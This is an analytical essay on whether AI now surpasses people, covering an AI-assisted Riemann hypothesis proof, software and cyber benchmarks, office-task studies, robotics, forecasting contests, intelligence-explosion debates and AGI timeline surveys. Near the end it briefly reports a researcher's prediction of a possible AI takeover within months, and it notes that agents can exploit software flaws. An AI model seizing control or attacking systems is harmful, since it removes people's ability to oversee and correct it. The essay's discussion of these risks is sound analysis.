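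In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to help develop ways to deliberately slow AI development. In a comment published with the statement, one contributor wrote that the leading labs had almost reached AI that could outdo the best people by nearly every metric of intelligence, though they had not reached it yet. But much of what people do at work has no metric, so a machine could beat people on nearly every metric and still not surpass them in much of their work.

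### Mathematics

Machines have surpassed people furthest in mathematics. The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is a conjecture about where a certain function can equal zero, and it limits how much the spacing of the prime numbers can differ from what is expected. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved it. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, writes that this is probably more Lean than people had ever written.

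Volunteers spent the next day checking the proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that dozens of people compiled the code and got the same output. Two separate tools confirmed that the code proves the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several independent programs checked the logic. Two of those programs have been formally proved unable to accept a false proof.

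A mathematician working with a machine, rather than a machine alone, proved the Riemann hypothesis after 167 years of failed attempts by mathematicians. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge steered the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and that he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. According to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026), an unreleased version of Claude had tried and failed to prove the hypothesis in August, although it did improve a known result about how many of the zeta function's zeros obey it. Anthropic may also have improved the model between August and November, so comparing the two attempts does not show how much Alpöge's guidance contributed.

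OpenAI's results are better evidence of what machines can do with little help. Its models settled a well-known conjecture of Paul Erdős in May and the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, in September. In October the company released hundreds of results at once. Most of them took a single prompt each, according to a Quanta Magazine article that Torres (2026) summarises in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*.

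AI agents have also turned existing human proofs into computer-checked ones. In *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic describes how dozens of agents under one researcher did this for Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (October 2026) reports that the company's agents took 24 days to do the same for the classification of finite simple groups, a proof of about 15,000 pages, and found errors in it, most of them minor. A team led by Georges Gonthier spent six years on one part of the classification, the odd order theorem, and finished in 2012. The agents were much faster than specialists at this work, but people had already found the proofs.

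Mathematicians also want to understand why a theorem is true, and here the machines' lead is less clear. Written versions of Alpöge's argument ran to more than 250,000 pages, so he did not publish it as an ordinary paper. On the day of his announcement, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Torres notes that readers using AI models reported problems in the draft within hours. If Masullo can repair it, people may learn more from it than from the correct proof they already have.

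### Software, security and AI research

The research organisation METR measures a model's skill at software by its *time horizon*, the length of the tasks it can complete at a given success rate, based on how long they take a human expert. In April 2026 the best model could complete 1.5-hour tasks with 80 per cent success. On 8 May METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which reached 3 hours and 6 minutes, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

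A time horizon measures tasks by how long they take people, so it doesn't show whether the model or the person is better at them. A model with a three-hour horizon fails one in five of the tasks that take an expert three hours, but it may finish the other four in minutes. That may be better than hiring an expert if a company can test the results cheaply, but it may be worse if the company can't.

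In security, another contributor to *Pacing the Frontier* reported that AI agents can now find and exploit flaws in real software, citing the CyberGym and ExploitGym tests. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* reported that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting flaws, but found no clear practical improvement in its ability to discover them. These results compare models with a set of tasks or with earlier models, so they don't establish whether an agent is better than a good professional hacker. However, an attacker who can run a thousand agents at once may not need each one to be that good.

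Published figures on AI research show how people and machines divide the work. In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26 per cent of the company's research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. The estimate relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people supervised the work Claude led. Claude could lead a task because it does the task better than a researcher, or because it does it adequately and the researcher has something more important to do. The increase is striking in either case, but only the first explanation would mean that Claude had passed the researchers at those tasks.

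### Ordinary office work

Proofs and programs are unusual because a computer can often check them. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) studied more ordinary work, drawing up more than 6,000 text-based tasks from the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations. Experienced workers provided over 60,000 evaluations of AI's answers. In the second quarter of 2024, models succeeded at about 60 per cent of tasks that take a person an hour and a half, and by the third quarter of 2025 at more than 70 per cent.

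The study projects that AI will succeed at 88 to 97 per cent of most types of text-based tasks by 2030 if the trend continues. It counts work of "minimally sufficient quality" as a success, a standard that would let a person keep a job without being the best at it. The study is therefore evidence that AI can do most kinds of text work acceptably, but much weaker evidence that AI has surpassed the people who do it.

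Errors also accumulate when a job consists of several tasks. If a project needs five tasks in a row, each with a 70 per cent chance of success, and nobody corrects mistakes, the project succeeds only 17 per cent of the time. At 95 per cent per task, it succeeds 77 per cent of the time. A moderate improvement in each task can therefore turn a system that usually fails without supervision into one that usually works.

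Mertens and colleagues found that AI had improved gradually across a broad range of tasks, with few sudden jumps in narrow areas. Mathematics in 2026 looks different, because the proof of the most famous problem came only six months after a language model first settled a fairly famous one. Both descriptions may be right, since an open problem is either solved or not, and steady improvement can therefore produce no solutions for years and then many at once.

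### Physical skill

Chilson and Schwitzgebel include five-finger grasping among the human abilities that take intelligence. Machines have beaten the best people in some physical contests. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (2023), by Elia Kaufmann and colleagues, reports that an AI-controlled drone won 15 of 25 races against three human champions. A table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind won only 13 of 29 matches in 2024. It beat all the beginners and lost to all the most advanced players.

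Those results are old for this field, and robots have had time to improve since. But each machine could do only one sport, and the drone had learned only one course. Beating a champion on a known track is weak evidence that a robot could do a job like plumbing, which involves working in cramped spaces not designed for robots, often on pipes that someone else fitted badly.

Many forecasts avoid the difficulty by leaving out physical work. The Forecasting Research Institute gives its panel a definition of AGI that covers only non-physical tasks, so a system could meet it without being able to tie a shoelace. Bostrom's definition refers to cognitive performance in "domains of interest". Controlling a hand is partly cognitive, so how close machines are to passing us in virtually all domains depends partly on whether we count it as a separate one.

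### Forecasting and the ceiling on performance

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that machines can far surpass people in most fields that matter. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish intelligence from power, the ability to change one's surroundings. People gained their power over the planet through better knowledge and tools while their brains stayed much the same, and Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as another such tool. If they are right, a machine that outperforms unaided people does not necessarily gain power over people who have machines of their own.

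They also argue that games like chess are unusual because a position contains all the information a player needs, so a machine that calculates better can win nearly every time. In much of life, even a perfect reasoner would make mistakes, because events are partly unpredictable. They therefore predicted that AI would not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially if the humans worked in teams and had simple automated tools.

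A common way of scoring forecasts shows how such a ceiling could work. The *Brier score* of a yes-or-no forecast is

(probability given − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. Suppose that an event really has a 70 per cent chance of happening, given everything anyone could know. A perfect forecaster says 70 per cent and scores 0.21 on average. Someone who says 60 per cent scores 0.22, and someone who says 50 per cent scores 0.25. If good human forecasters are usually within ten points of the true probability, no machine could beat them by much.

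The forecasting site Metaculus has tested this by comparing a team of professional forecasters with a team of the best bots on the same questions. The table gives the professionals' lead, with zero meaning equal accuracy. The last figure comes from Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026).

| Period | Professionals' lead, in points |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | 11.3 |
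| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | 17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 20.0 |
| May to August 2026 | 0.26 |

Wilson calls the latest result a statistical tie. According to Metaculus, the gap was similarly small in spring 2026, when 173 bots forecast on 297 scored questions.

Bots have done even better in the Metaculus Cup, an open contest for people and machines. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that people came first and second in an earlier Cup, and an AI from the company Preseen came third. In September 2026, AFP reported, AI systems took the top two places. A Cup has only about fifty questions, so luck plays a large part. The leading bots are also specialised systems. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, a simpler bot that Metaculus built from Claude 4.5 Sonnet and a news search came 33rd in the spring Cup. That was ahead of nearly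 all the 1,130 entrants, but in the bottom half of the 54 people who had answered most of the questions.

A third comparison, ForecastBench, also suggests that machines now predict about as well as *superforecasters*, people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions. But its superforecasters last made predictions in 2024, so the organisers have to estimate how well superforecasters would do now. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* finds the results more consistent with a tie than with a lead for the machines.

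Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has therefore held so far, at least against teams of professionals. But the professionals' lead over the bots shrank from 20 points to almost nothing in about a year, so the next few tournaments will be a harder test. If people are already close to the limit of what anyone can foresee, the bots should level off at about their present standard. If the bots pull several points ahead instead, the limit must be higher than the level people had reached.

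The limit also depends on what a forecaster knows. Someone who has read the national polls may rightly give a candidate a 70 per cent chance of winning, while someone who has also read every local newspaper may rightly give the same candidate 90 per cent. No person has time to read that much for hundreds of elections, but a machine might. Machines can also update thousands of forecasts every hour, which could be very valuable to a government or an investor even if no single forecast were more accurate than a professional's.

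Economic evidence so far supports Narayanan and Kapoor on power. Todd (2026) notes in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that AI has not yet had large effects on GDP or employment, even though its abilities grew faster than most people expected. Surpassing people on a test evidently does not bring control of much of the world, at least not immediately.

Their argument is weaker for the longer run because it depends on people continuing to contribute something important when they work with machines. For some years after Deep Blue, a strong player with a computer could beat a computer alone, but today's chess programs gain little or nothing from a human partner. The same may be happening in much of mathematics, if OpenAI's models can settle open questions from one prompt. People could still keep power over machines that work just as well without their advice,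 but they would have to rely on laws and technical controls rather than on their skill.

### Will the next improvements be harder to find?

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, David Thorstad argues that AI is unlikely to improve itself explosively, because good ideas get harder to find and progress runs into bottlenecks. His best-known evidence is that doubling the number of transistors on a chip, which engineers have done about every two years, now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

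Harder ideas slow progress only if difficulty grows faster than the ability to do research. Suppose each generation of AI does research twice as fast as the one before. If each improvement takes one and a half times as much research as the last, each generation will take three quarters as long as the previous one, and progress will accelerate. If each improvement takes three times as much research as the last, each generation will take one and a half times as long, and progress will slow.

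Thorstad's own example can also support an argument against his view. During the four decades in which chips became 18 times harder to improve, the number of transistors on a chip rose roughly a millionfold. People did the research, so better chips did not give the industry a million times as many researchers. If AI systems running on chips could do the research, the extra computing power might outweigh the extra difficulty many times over.

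He answers that more computing power often brings only modest gains in performance, as it did in chess and weather forecasting. A million times as many transistors need not produce anything close to a million times as much useful research. Data from chips therefore cannot settle whether the effort outpaces the difficulty in AI research.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also mentions two bottlenecks in AI research. Researchers have to work with unclear goals, and finding out whether a change to an algorithm has improved a model takes a long time. An AI that invents a hundred promising changes in an afternoon still has to test them, and tests use scarce computing power.

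The latest direct evidence comes from METR's November 2026 study of research at Anthropic. According to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), capabilities were advancing about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025, and AI's own contribution to research probably caused most of the acceleration. METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further.

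This is a serious challenge to Thorstad, but the study covers one company over about a year, and bottlenecks may appear only after the rest of the work has sped up. "Twice as fast" is also measured on Epoch AI's capability index, where the size of a gap is partly a matter of convention. The date on which Claude completed a fixed research task would be easier to interpret.

Forecasters had not expected so much acceleration. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a pilot study that asked how likely it was that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it had from 2018 to 2024, a threefold acceleration. The median answer was 20 per cent among experts in AI forecasting and 8 per cent among superforecasters. The superforecasters' estimates rose to 18 per cent for a future in which AI beat human researchers at month-long projects. A threefold acceleration is the top of METR's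 range, although METR used a more recent period as its baseline.

AI researchers disagree, and their views seem to depend partly on where they work. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. Those in universities were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at leading labs. This could be because people at the labs can see unpublished results, or because they have reasons to believe in what they are building.

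Machines may still surpass people even if Thorstad's argument against an intelligence explosion is right. Bostrom's basic forecast would also come true if machines overtook people one field at a time over fifty years.

### Cost, limits and stubborn weaknesses

Cost is one of two further reasons Kelly gives to expect a ceiling. A computer could in principle imitate any kind of thinking, but he argues that a really human-like mind would have to run on something very like human tissue, and that imitating it in silicon would be too slow and expensive. He therefore expects machines to think in ways unlike ours.

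He may be right about that, but a machine does not have to think like us to outperform us. No mathematician produces 17 million lines of Lean, but that does not make Alpöge's proof less valid. Machines can also be copied, which spreads the cost of training. If a company spends $1 billion on training a model and runs a million copies, each copy's share is $1,000. Running the copies also costs money, which could keep machines out of some jobs. The Forecasting Research Institute allows for this by counting a system as AGI only if running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

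Kelly also argues that intelligence probably has a limit, since nothing else we know of is infinite, and that we have no good reason to assume the limit is far above human intelligence. But the forecast doesn't require intelligence to be infinite, and the limit seems to differ between fields. The best human performance at proving theorems turned out to be well below what was possible, while the best at forecasting elections may be quite close to it. A machine might therefore be enormously better than people at some things and only slightly better at others. It would then not meet Bostrom's definition, which requires it to "greatly" exceed people in virtually all fields.

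Chilson and Schwitzgebel, by contrast, think that even the most capable AI will sometimes fail at seemingly obvious tasks, because its intelligence is so unlike ours. Williams imagines a world in which AI can solve the hardest problems in mathematics but struggles to plan a wedding. Planning a wedding takes no deep reasoning, but nobody can check the result by computer, and the planner has to deal with relatives who don't say what they want and suppliers who don't reply, and decide where to seat a divorced couple.

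The best reply is that a weakness rarely lasts long once developers can measure it. For example, the best score on the ARC-AGI-3 games rose from almost nothing to full marks during 2026, with some help from the developer's software. This argument is weaker for a task like organizing a wedding. Developers can measure success at a game thousands of times a day, but they have to wait months to find out whether a wedding went well, and guests may disagree about whether it did.

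People may keep some advantages for a long time in work that is slow to judge or hard to score. A few such advantages would not matter under Bostrom's definition, which requires machines to surpass people only in "virtually all" domains. They would matter more if other tasks depended on the same skills. A machine that can't tell what people want when they won't say it would be a poor wedding planner, manager, diplomat or doctor.

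### When do forecasters expect it to happen?

Recent forecasts of AI progress have mostly been too cautious. Todd compared predictions with what happened over 18 months and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Developments they expected in six months took between six and 18 months.

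AI's progress in mathematics surprised people most. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve an unsolved problem like the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. Todd predicted in 2025 that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems with known answers, by the end of 2026. It reached 94 per cent by September. Not long before Alpöge's announcement, Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050.

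These errors are a reason to move other forecasts earlier, but it is hard to say by how much. The errors were about tests and problems with definite answers, where AI has improved fastest. The same forecasters were right that AI would have little effect on GDP and employment by now.

Several well-known commentators changed their minds in November 2026. Earlier in the year, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, he now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. The speed of progress in mathematics was a major reason. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano went further, predicting very rapid progress soon and a possible AI takeover within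 6 to 12 months.

Patel's inference depends on whether AI research resembles mathematics. Both involve difficult reasoning, and much of AI research is programming, which a computer can often check. But AI researchers, unlike mathematicians, have to run experiments on expensive chips. Going from AI research to "every field" is an even larger step, because in some fields it takes years to check an answer.

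Ege Erdil, a researcher who joined a debate on Patel's podcast on 27 November, expects a longer wait. He gave about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and his median estimate for full automation was 2040. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025), he had argued that better software alone is unlikely to set off an explosion, because researchers need more computing power to discover and test it. The gap between Erdil and Patel is smaller than it looks, because full automation requires more than matching experts and includes, for example, physical jobs for which somebody has to build robots.

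Surveys of larger groups generally give later dates, as the table shows. The first two rows come from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, and the next two from a survey that *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) discusses. The last comes from the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, which describes an earlier survey open to anyone.

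| Who answered | What has to happen | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, April–May 2026 | AI beats nine in ten professionals at 90 per cent of non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 |
| Superforecasters, April–May 2026 | The same | 2047 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines outperform people at every task | 2047 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Every occupation becomes fully automatable | 2116 |
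| Volunteers, 2025 | AI is better than people at every cognitive task | 2030 |

The dates in the first two rows assume that AGI arrives before 2100, to which both groups gave a median probability of 80 per cent. Allowing for the other 20 per cent moves the experts' median date from 2050 to about 2057, if we interpolate between their original median and their 75 per cent mark of 2065.

The 69-year gap between the researchers' two answers is odd, because occupations consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task better than people could presumably do every occupation. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* explains the later date by saying that full automation also requires businesses to adopt the technology. But the survey asked researchers about feasibility, not adoption, so much of the gap probably comes from the wording. People who picture a whole occupation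 may think of difficulties that don't occur to them when they consider tasks in general. The survey also found that the median date for "every task" was 13 years earlier than it had been the year before. Answers this unstable are better evidence of which way opinion is moving than of any particular date.

In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. The 2023 survey had asked when machines would surpass people if scientific work continued without serious disruption. If governments slowed or stopped that development, this condition would no longer hold, and machines could surpass people much later than any of the dates in the table.
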